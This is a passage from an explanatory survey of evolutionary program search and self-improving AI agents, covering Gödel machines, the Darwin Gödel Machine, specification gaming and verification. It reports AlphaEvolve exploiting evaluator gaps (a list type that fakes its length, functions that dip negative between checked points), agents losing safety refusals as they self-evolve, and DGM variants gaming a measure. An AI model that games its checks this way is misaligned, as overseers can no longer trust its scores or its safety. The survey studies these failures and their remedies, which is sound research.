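ShinkaEvolve's filter against near-copies doesn't solve this problem, because a program can be new as a whole and still contain many recycled lines. Pelleriti and colleagues found similar recycling in all four frameworks. They suggest showing the model the lines already deleted in a program's ancestry. Gurkan and colleagues' prompts contained only the parent program, so the model couldn't detect when it was returning to an earlier one.

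## Can a system evolve its own code?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs, but the systems themselves stay mostly the same during a run. If a system could also improve its own code, it might get better at making further improvements. How far this goes depends on which of four things can change:

- The program being sought, such as a bin-packing rule.
- The agent's surrounding code, which is the ordinary software that gives the language model tools, writes its prompts and decides when it should try again.
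- The search procedure, which picks parents, requests changes and decides what to keep.
- The model's weights.

FunSearch changes only the program, while SOAR also changes the weights.

### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that can rewrite all of its own software, but only after proving that the change is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and what it knows about its environment. A utility function defines its goal, such as maximising the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

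The searcher produces pairs, each made of a new program and an attempted proof. The machine switches to the new program once it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting would be better, the inequality is false and the machine can't prove it, provided its axioms are consistent. The machine therefore never adopts a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a large one.

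Some of these proofs are easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power, the machine has to ignore some good rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove.

Limited computing power makes the search itself an obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps per second, the searcher could take about 3,000 years to give that program a single step.

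A more basic problem for a coding agent built on a language model is that nobody has axioms that predict how the model will respond to a change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which might help one agent and confuse another. Programmers constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful, after trying them out. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the limits of proof shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

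### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works in the same way as those programmers. It starts with one coding agent, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can only display or overwrite whole files. The agent's own code is the program being sought, while the search procedure and the model's weights stay fixed. Each iteration has five steps:

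1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second language model, o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The evaluator gives the child ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

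The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours good agents, and the second favours those the system has rarely used. With three agents in the archive, this could give:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
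| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real Python software, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, an agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

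The Polyglot figures come from the 50 tasks that the system used to compare its agents. On the full benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as we would expect if luck on those tasks helped determine the winner. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since its 200 tasks also helped to rank the agents.

The evolved changes resemble those a programmer might have made. The agents gained the ability to view selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. They also began to try again if their first attempt changed only test files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score.

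Some of these improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. This second gain is too small to show that the improvements transfer between models, although Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that they do.

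### How much came from self-modification?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system without some of its parts:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

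In the version in the third row, agents still improve and the archive still grows, but the improved agents never write the next change. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. The difference suggests that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying agents. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version.

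The archive made a bigger difference. Without it, one harmful change became the starting point for everything that followed. Always choosing the best agent worked much better than having no archive, but not as well as giving every agent a chance of being chosen. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, another self-editing agent from 2025, which also has its best agent write the next change.

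These comparisons didn't give each version the same budget. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point gap between the second and third rows is therefore probably not just luck, but its size is uncertain.

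For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change. Nobody used the evolved agents for real software development. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour, although in a separate experiment some variants scored better on the measure without improving the behaviour it stood for.

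### Choosing better ancestors

An agent that solves fewer tasks can be the better one to modify. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants solve 30% and 35%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants solve 45% and 50%. B looks like the better ancestor despite its lower score.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) therefore judges an agent by the combined performance of its descendants. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system must estimate this value from the descendants produced so far. It scored higher than earlier self-improving agents on both benchmarks and used less processor time.

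In DGM, separate branches can't learn from each other. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, selected two parents at a time and showed each of them the other's code changes, failed attempts and test results. Their score for choosing parents is

α × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of similar agents. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15. One that solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.20, so it ranks higher.

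| Benchmark | Group-evolving agents | DGM-style baseline | Agent designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% | 52.0% |

The comparison with the baseline is reasonably fair, because both methods produced about the same number of agents and used the same models. The improvement over the starting agent, which scored 20.0% on SWE-bench, is harder to interpret because Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The comparison with agents designed by people also mixes the effects of the agent and the model, because those agents used GPT-5.

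In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), coding agents had a limited time to build agents around smaller language models. The agents they built rarely matched those designed by people, and none fully surpassed the human-designed baseline on SWE-bench.

Other systems change the search procedure too. EvoX, one of the four frameworks that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, adapts its search strategy during a run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues left this part of DGM fixed because of their budget. A system can evaluate a new search procedure only by running a search with it, which takes far more computation than testing one agent.

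### Rewriting a service while it runs

DGM's agents changed between tests, but some systems change their code during use. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, modifies its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a service that runs language models for many users.

Such a service has to decide how to divide requests and models among its processors. A new plan may be more efficient, but calculating it and moving data between machines take time. The best compromise depends on the traffic. In one test, a policy designed for steady traffic had 40% lower throughput than an adaptive policy because of sudden bursts, and a policy designed for bursts had 35% lower throughput because it did poorly in quiet periods.

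Autopoiesis evolves two functions. One decides when to make a new plan, and the other makes it. While the current version handles users' requests, a separate process records recent traffic, has a language model write new versions, and replays the traffic in a simulator to score them. The simulator adds up the time spent working under an outdated plan, switching plans and working under the new plan:

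| Policy | New plans | Outdated plan | Switching | New plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 | 7.6 s | 12.0 s | 25.2 s | 44.8 s |
| Child A | 5 | 5.5 s | 4.0 s | 24.0 s | 33.5 s |
| Child B | 1 | 10.0 s | 17.0 s | 23.0 s | 50.0 s |

The language model receives this breakdown, which shows that frequent, small adjustments helped. When the search finds a better policy, the service loads it at its next check without interrupting requests. Time limits stop candidates that get stuck in long calculations.

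Jiang and colleagues report improvements over existing systems of 34% on average and up to 53%. The simulator matters more here than in an offline search, because if it overestimates a policy, the mistake affects real users before anyone has read the code. The search rewrites only the two planning functions, which limits the possible damage.

The systems differ mainly in which of the four things they alter:

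| System | Program being sought | Agent's surrounding code | Search procedure | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | In principle | In principle | In principle | In principle |
| DGM, Huxley-Gödel Machine and group-evolving agents | The agent itself | Yes | No | No |
| EvoX | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Autopoiesis | Yes, during use | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No | Only some prompt instructions | Not during a run |

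### AlphaEvolve and its own training

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system indirectly affects its own models. The evolved program determines how to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chips. They used half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes for the search and held out the other half for testing. The evolved program made the operation 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, reducing Gemini's total training time by 1%.

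AlphaEvolve made this operation 1.23 times as fast, so it now takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its previous time. That 19% saving reduced total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up about 5% of the total, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save.

With shorter training, a model that would have needed 100 days is ready after 99, but it is no better at finding the next improvement. Google could spend the extra day on more training, though 1% more would probably make little difference.

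Suppose each saving nevertheless led to another one that was r times as large. If r is less than 1, the savings add up to roughly

1% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1%/(1 − r).

With r = 0.5, this comes to only 2%. With r = 1, every round cuts the remaining time by another 1%, so halving it takes 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues said each round of feedback into the next AlphaEvolve takes months. At six months per round, 69 rounds would take more than 34 years.

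Runaway improvement would require r to stay above 1, so that each gain made the next one larger. A single gain of 1% is no evidence of that, but it doesn't rule it out, since a much stronger model might find larger savings in many parts of training at once.

### Losing safety along the way

An agent can get better at its task while losing a property that nobody tested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed their model's weights, their memory of earlier tasks, their tools or their workflow (the order of their steps). The researchers compared each agent's behaviour before and after the changes, for example by asking it to write malicious code.

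After one coding agent began using memory it had collected from ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, a search for a workflow that solved more ordinary coding problems reduced a second agent's refusal rate from 46.3% to 6.3%.

The weights stayed the same in both experiments, so a safety test of the language model alone would have missed the change. Both agents had adapted to tasks in which completing the request was always the right response, and the score never rewarded a refusal. Neither agent had to be trained to comply with harmful requests.

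When agents looked for tools from outside sources, they failed to recognise and reject nearly 84% of those that contained malicious code. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also tended to become less safe.

Shao and colleagues tried telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references. It then refused more of the malicious requests, but still far fewer than before it had any memories. DGM's evaluator would not have detected a loss like this, because it tests only whether an agent can program. Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the evaluation, which would at least lead the search to favour agents that remain safe.

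## Why do evolved programs meet the score and miss the intention?

The agents that Shao and colleagues studied lost some of their safeguards because they had adapted to tasks whose scores ignored safety. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a program scores well without doing what the score's designer intended. The term doesn't imply that the program has a plan, since selection keeps whatever scores well, whether or not anyone wanted it.

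### The argument and where it fails

The argument for expecting specification gaming has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection depends only on the score.
2. The score only approximates what its author wants.
3. A wide search reaches programs for which the score and the intention differ.
4. A more powerful search therefore finds more of these programs.

The first premise is true of any loop that runs without human intervention, but it covers only selection. The intention can still influence which changes are proposed. A language model receives a description of the task, so many of its edits address the real problem, which random mutations do only by luck. But a model that can write Python can also write code that exploits loopholes in ways random mutation hardly ever would.

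The second premise is true of most practical tasks, but it fails when the score measures exactly what people want. In the Ramsey problems, the only goal is a network without the forbidden patterns. If the checking code is correct, every network that beats the record is a real discovery, however strange the program that found it.

The third premise depends on what the programs can express and how easy the loopholes are to reach. A Python program can delete a file, for example, but a formula built from +, − and × can't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) observes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

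Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on how loopholes score compared with real solutions. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole that beats every honest program. If a search tries N independent candidates, the chance that it finds at least one loophole is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

If each candidate program independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a loophole in the scoring, the chance that at least one does is 1% for 100 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. An evolutionary search then copies the program that exploits the loophole, because it has the highest score.

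The situation is different if an honest solution can also get the maximum score. Let q be the share of candidates that reach the maximum through a loophole and g the share that solve the problem. The first candidate with a perfect score exploits a loophole with probability

q/(q + g),

and trying more candidates doesn't change this. If loopholes are nine times as common as solutions, the probability is 90%. A better search method that makes real solutions easier to find could even reduce it. The conclusion is therefore most convincing when the score has no upper limit, or when real solutions are very rare.

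### Five cases from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. Four of the cases were:

| Researcher | Intended task | Score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims | Simulated creatures that move over land | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Peter Krcah | Simulated creatures that jump | Greatest height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole with a heavy top, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air |
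| Robert Feldt | Brakes that gently stop aircraft on a carrier | Low mechanical stress in a simulator | Forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero |
| William Punch | Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy in a physicists' model | All the atoms at the same point |

Sims's creatures could score well by falling over because the score measured only speed. A rigid column 20 metres tall that topples around its base moves its centre 10 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, it averages 1 metre per second without taking a step. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

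Krcah's score was his second attempt. The first measured the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored highly by being tall towers that did not move. The second measured the height of the lowest block, which should have ruled out towers because their lowest block stays on the ground. By this measure, some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were not jumping that high.

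In these two cases, the simulator measured the chosen quantity correctly, but it was the wrong quantity. Feldt and Punch chose sensible quantities, but their simulators miscalculated them in extreme cases. Such errors can be hard to eliminate. After the physicists changed their model to keep the atoms apart, the search found arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

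In the fifth case, the programs behaved differently when tested. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

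Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but organisms evolved that randomly either performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing replication rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

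These stories don't show how often specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, or those with loopholes the researchers never noticed. The collection does show that the problem occurs in very different systems, from simulated bodies to models of atoms.

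### Bug repairs that delete the feature

Researchers in automatic bug repair have counted programs that meet the score but miss the intention. The repair tool GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It creates variants by deleting, inserting or replacing statements, and a variant's fitness is the number of tests it passes. A variant that passes them all counts as a repair, or *patch*.

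Some of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes also come from GenProg. In one experiment, the tests checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and then it and every other variant got perfect scores.

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches behind that claim:

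| | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output for every input in the tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches gave wrong output on inputs that were already in the tests. GenProg had accepted them because of faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that its output was right. For the programming language PHP, the test script was a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore crash the script that was testing it, and GenProg could count the crash as a pass.

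Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting a command that leaves a function or the program early. A simplified example shows how deletion can pass a test:

```
if size > 100:
    return "too large"
copy(data)
```

Suppose the program has room for 200 units, so the limit of 100 is a mistake. A test with 150 units fails because the program rejects valid data. Deleting the first two lines makes the test pass. If no test uses more than 200 units, the score doesn't show that larger inputs now make the program write past the end of its memory. One of the real patches removed a faulty check from libtiff and brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

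Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. On this benchmark, its systematic deletion did at least as well as GenProg's evolutionary search. Kali found correct patches for three defects, compared with GenProg's two, and patches that passed the tests for 27, compared with GenProg's 18.

One reason is that the score gave the search very little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test. With 20 tests, such a program scores 19 and a patch that passes them all scores 20, so no intermediate score can mark partial progress. Correct repairs were also rare among the programs GenProg could reach. Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 105 were wrong, as we would expect if q were 21 times as large as g.

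Better tests eliminated GenProg's false repairs but didn't lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After the researchers added tests for these too, it found none.

Some of the researchers were developing rival repair systems, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they supplied a test that each wrong patch fails, so others can check their verdicts. The results apply to one set of programs and an early repair system, not to current language models. They still show how misleading a success rate can be when it comes from the same tests that guided the search.

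### A check with gaps

Systems that use language models have the same problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in an evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, a function may have to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at certain points.

Suppose the task is to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average. No valid function can have an average below 0. The evaluator calculates the average correctly, but checks the sign only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now take

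f(x) = 1 − 3 sin²(10πx).

At each of the eleven points, the sine is 0 and f is 1, so the function passes. Halfway between two points, the sine is 1 or −1 and f is −2. The average of sin² over the interval is ½, so the average of f is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which is impossible for a valid function. Replacing the 3 with 1,000 lowers the average to −499. The score has no limit, so a search that finds this trick can keep improving its score.

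Checking more points would catch this function, but not a faster wave that returns to 1 at all the new points. Random points are harder to exploit, though they can miss a narrow dip. If the function is negative on only one millionth of the interval, 1,000 random points will miss the dip 99.9% of the time.

Georgiev and colleagues met a related problem in their first experiment. The task was to find a curve, with an area of 1 under it, that overlaps as much as possible with copies of itself shifted by any distance from 0 to 1. The score was the smallest of these overlaps. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411, so any score above that had to be wrong, but the bound couldn't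 expose a false score below it.

Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size if they tried the problem again. A step function is constant on each interval, so an evaluator can check all of its values instead of sampling points and leaving gaps between them. But the restriction also excludes any solution that isn't a step function.

Loopholes can also involve the programming language. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, one user of AlphaEvolve found that it had written a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python, such a type could look like this:

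```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

If a program returns the numbers 1, 2 and 4 in such a list, an evaluator that checks the length gets 1,000. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but this trick works through the data that the evaluator receives. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent it.

### Scores on hidden tests

A program can also fit the particular cases in the evaluator without exploiting any error in it. Pelleriti and colleagues looked for this *overfitting* in the programming-contest runs of their EvoTrace dataset. Each contest has public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determine the real result. The researchers took programs whose public scores had improved and measured them on the private tests:

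| Framework | Cases | Better on private tests | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. The counts above give three, because ShinkaEvolve got worse in two of six cases. A more detailed table in the same paper lists eight results for ShinkaEvolve, lowering its share to 25%. With so few cases, one or two results can move a framework across the 30% threshold, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks.

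Overall, improvements on the public tests carried over to the private tests in only 9 of 30 cases. In another 9, the private result got worse. Six of these losses were small, and the other three ranged from 489 to 1,995 points on the contest's rating scale. On one problem, both OpenEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's programs improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

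### Remedies and their limits

Held-out tests can reveal overfitting only if they stay out of the search. Suppose a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If a researcher tries 50 such programs and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Choosing a program because it passed makes the test part of the search. New cases also don't help if the rule for judging them is wrong. A program that always returns an empty list would pass every test that checks only whether the output is in order.

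**Exact arithmetic** removes loopholes that depend on rounding or overflow, such as the one in Feldt's simulator. In the kissing number problem, the evaluator adds up how much the balls overlap, and only a total of exactly 0 is valid. Computers round most decimals, so AlphaEvolve often ended with a tiny overlap. Georgiev and colleagues accepted such arrangements only when the overlap was small enough for a mathematical argument to guarantee an exact solution nearby. If all coordinates are whole numbers, an evaluator can avoid rounding by comparing squared distances, which are also whole numbers. But exact arithmetic wouldn't have helped Sims, because his simulator measured the speed of a falling tower correctly.

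**Varied evaluators** make it harder for programs to exploit a regular pattern in the tests. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, simulated animals had to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. But random inputs weren't enough for Ofria, because his organisms could still pass by chance.

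Using several evaluators helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three evaluators independently misses 10% of faulty programs, only 0.1% get past all of them. If all three miss the same programs, 10% still get past. Even a proof that covers every input depends on someone correctly stating what the program should do.

**Expert supervision** can catch problems that nobody anticipated. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before each run, a language model checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught many of the common ones, but new ones often emerged during the search. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

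The mathematicians therefore often began with a short run, looked at pictures of the results as well as the scores, and restarted with a better evaluator. They added penalties for invalid solutions and extra measures for cross-checking, such as the best score among solutions with no violations.

Changing the score to give partial credit can also create a new gap between the score and the goal. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting the cuts gave the search too little guidance, so a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested also allowing solutions that missed some edges, with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

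In the study, Google researchers were evaluating their own interface. It had no comparison group and didn't report how many of the experiments ran into loopholes, so it can't show how much supervision reduces them. Supervision also depends on whether an expert can recognise a bad solution. An optical engineer would immediately reject a design with a lens over 20 metres thick, another of Lehman and colleagues' examples. A patch that deletes a security check is much easier to miss, because the remaining code looks normal.

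## Can people understand and verify a program that nobody wrote?

An expert can reject a bad design only if something about it looks wrong, but some evolved designs look wrong even when they work. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a famous example, a circuit that Thompson evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex.

### Thompson's circuit

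The chip was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), whose logic cells can be rewired by software. Thompson used a 10×10 corner of these cells. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, and the 18 bits for each cell set its function and its connections to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

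An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or an external component, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. Earlier attempts, in which the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, had failed. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took more than two weeks. No circuit in the first generation could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one made no visible errors.

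Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path that led to the output, which left only about half of the circuit. Next, he fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1 and kept each change that didn't affect performance. This left 32 cells, some of which had no path to the output. One of these cells had other signals passing through it, but its own output went nowhere. Fixing that output still badly degraded the circuit.

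Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. Logic gates consist of transistors, which digital designers keep fully on or fully off. Thompson scored circuits only on the measured voltage, so evolution could also use the states in between.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range that the chip had experienced during the search, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, it flickered during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit's timing depended entirely on physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

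When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on a second chip, because no two chips are exactly alike, but he didn't try one in this experiment. To solve this, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature.

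### An accidental radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe experiments in which Layzell evolved circuits of ten transistors to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The first term rewarded any output, even noise. Layzell needed it because random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to start from.

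Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which the metal tracks on the circuit board picked up by acting as an aerial. The readings covered only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. This was also a loophole in the evaluator, since the formula measures a signal regardless of its source.

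Even genuine oscillators had hidden dependencies. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when reloaded, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while Layzell was measuring them, because the oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

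### Three kinds of opacity

People can fail to understand an evolved design for three reasons. The code may be too long or tangled to read. They may be able to read it but still not know why it works. Or the design may depend on conditions that nobody recorded, such as the temperature of a chip.

| | Can people read it? | Do they know why it works? | Does it depend on unrecorded conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
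| Tree program | Yes if it is small, often not if it is bloated | Often, after simplification | Rarely |
| Program written by a language model | Usually | Often not | Sometimes |
| Circuit evolved on hardware | Yes, as a wiring diagram | Only partly | Often |

The remedies differ too. Software can remove branches of a program tree that have no effect, which makes the program easier to read. This doesn't help when a language model has written a program that is already tidy. Anyone can read `cooling_rate = 0.99988`, but it takes experiments to find out whether that value is better than 0.99992, and why. Crutchfield and colleagues likewise needed experiments to decode their cellular automata. To find the unrecorded conditions that a system depends on, people have to test it under different conditions. Software can have such dependencies too, since a program that searches for 100 seconds may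 find a good answer only on a fast computer.

When a program is hard to interpret, as those from search mode often are, mathematicians can still study the object it finds. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built one from complicated surfaces that even Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, struggled to analyse. The researchers could work from the set itself without needing to understand the program. They replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and added some random choices, which gave a better construction than any previously known.

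### What passing the tests proves

A set of points needs to be checked only once, but a program that will receive new inputs needs evidence that it works on ones nobody has tried. People usually rely on tests for this evidence.

Suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs. The probability that it passes 300 random tests is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If a search produces 10,000 such programs, about 490 will pass on average. Related programs tend to share faults, so the actual number could be much higher or lower. If the search also produces ten correct programs, about 98% of the programs that pass are faulty.

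The same number of tests is much stronger evidence if we first choose one program and then draw 300 new tests. If its true failure rate is p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is below 5% whenever p is greater than

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After 300 passed tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 1% of inputs. The tests support this conclusion because they were not used to choose the program.

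We could also try to make up for the selection by using more tests. To keep the expected number of faulty programs that pass below 0.05, we would need

10,000 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 1,215 tests. But this calculation assumes that all 10,000 programs existed before any of them was tested. In an evolutionary search, later programs descend from those that did well, and can overfit the tests. Fresh tests on the final program are both cheaper and more reliable.

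A failure rate of 1% can still be far too high. A medical sensor that takes a reading every second would produce 864 wrong readings a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million fresh tests without a failure. The bound applies only to inputs and conditions like those in the tests. Thompson's circuit could pass thousands of tests at 31°C and still fail at 43°C.

### From a discovered pattern to a proof

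*Formal verification* avoids this problem with a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a precisely stated property. The proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. People or AI systems write the statement and proof in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, definitions and axioms.

Georgiev and colleagues combined evolution with this kind of checking for *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every direction. They worked in finite spaces, where coordinates are remainders after division by a prime number, and looked for sets with as few points as possible. They ran AlphaEvolve in generaliser mode, scoring each program on many primes.

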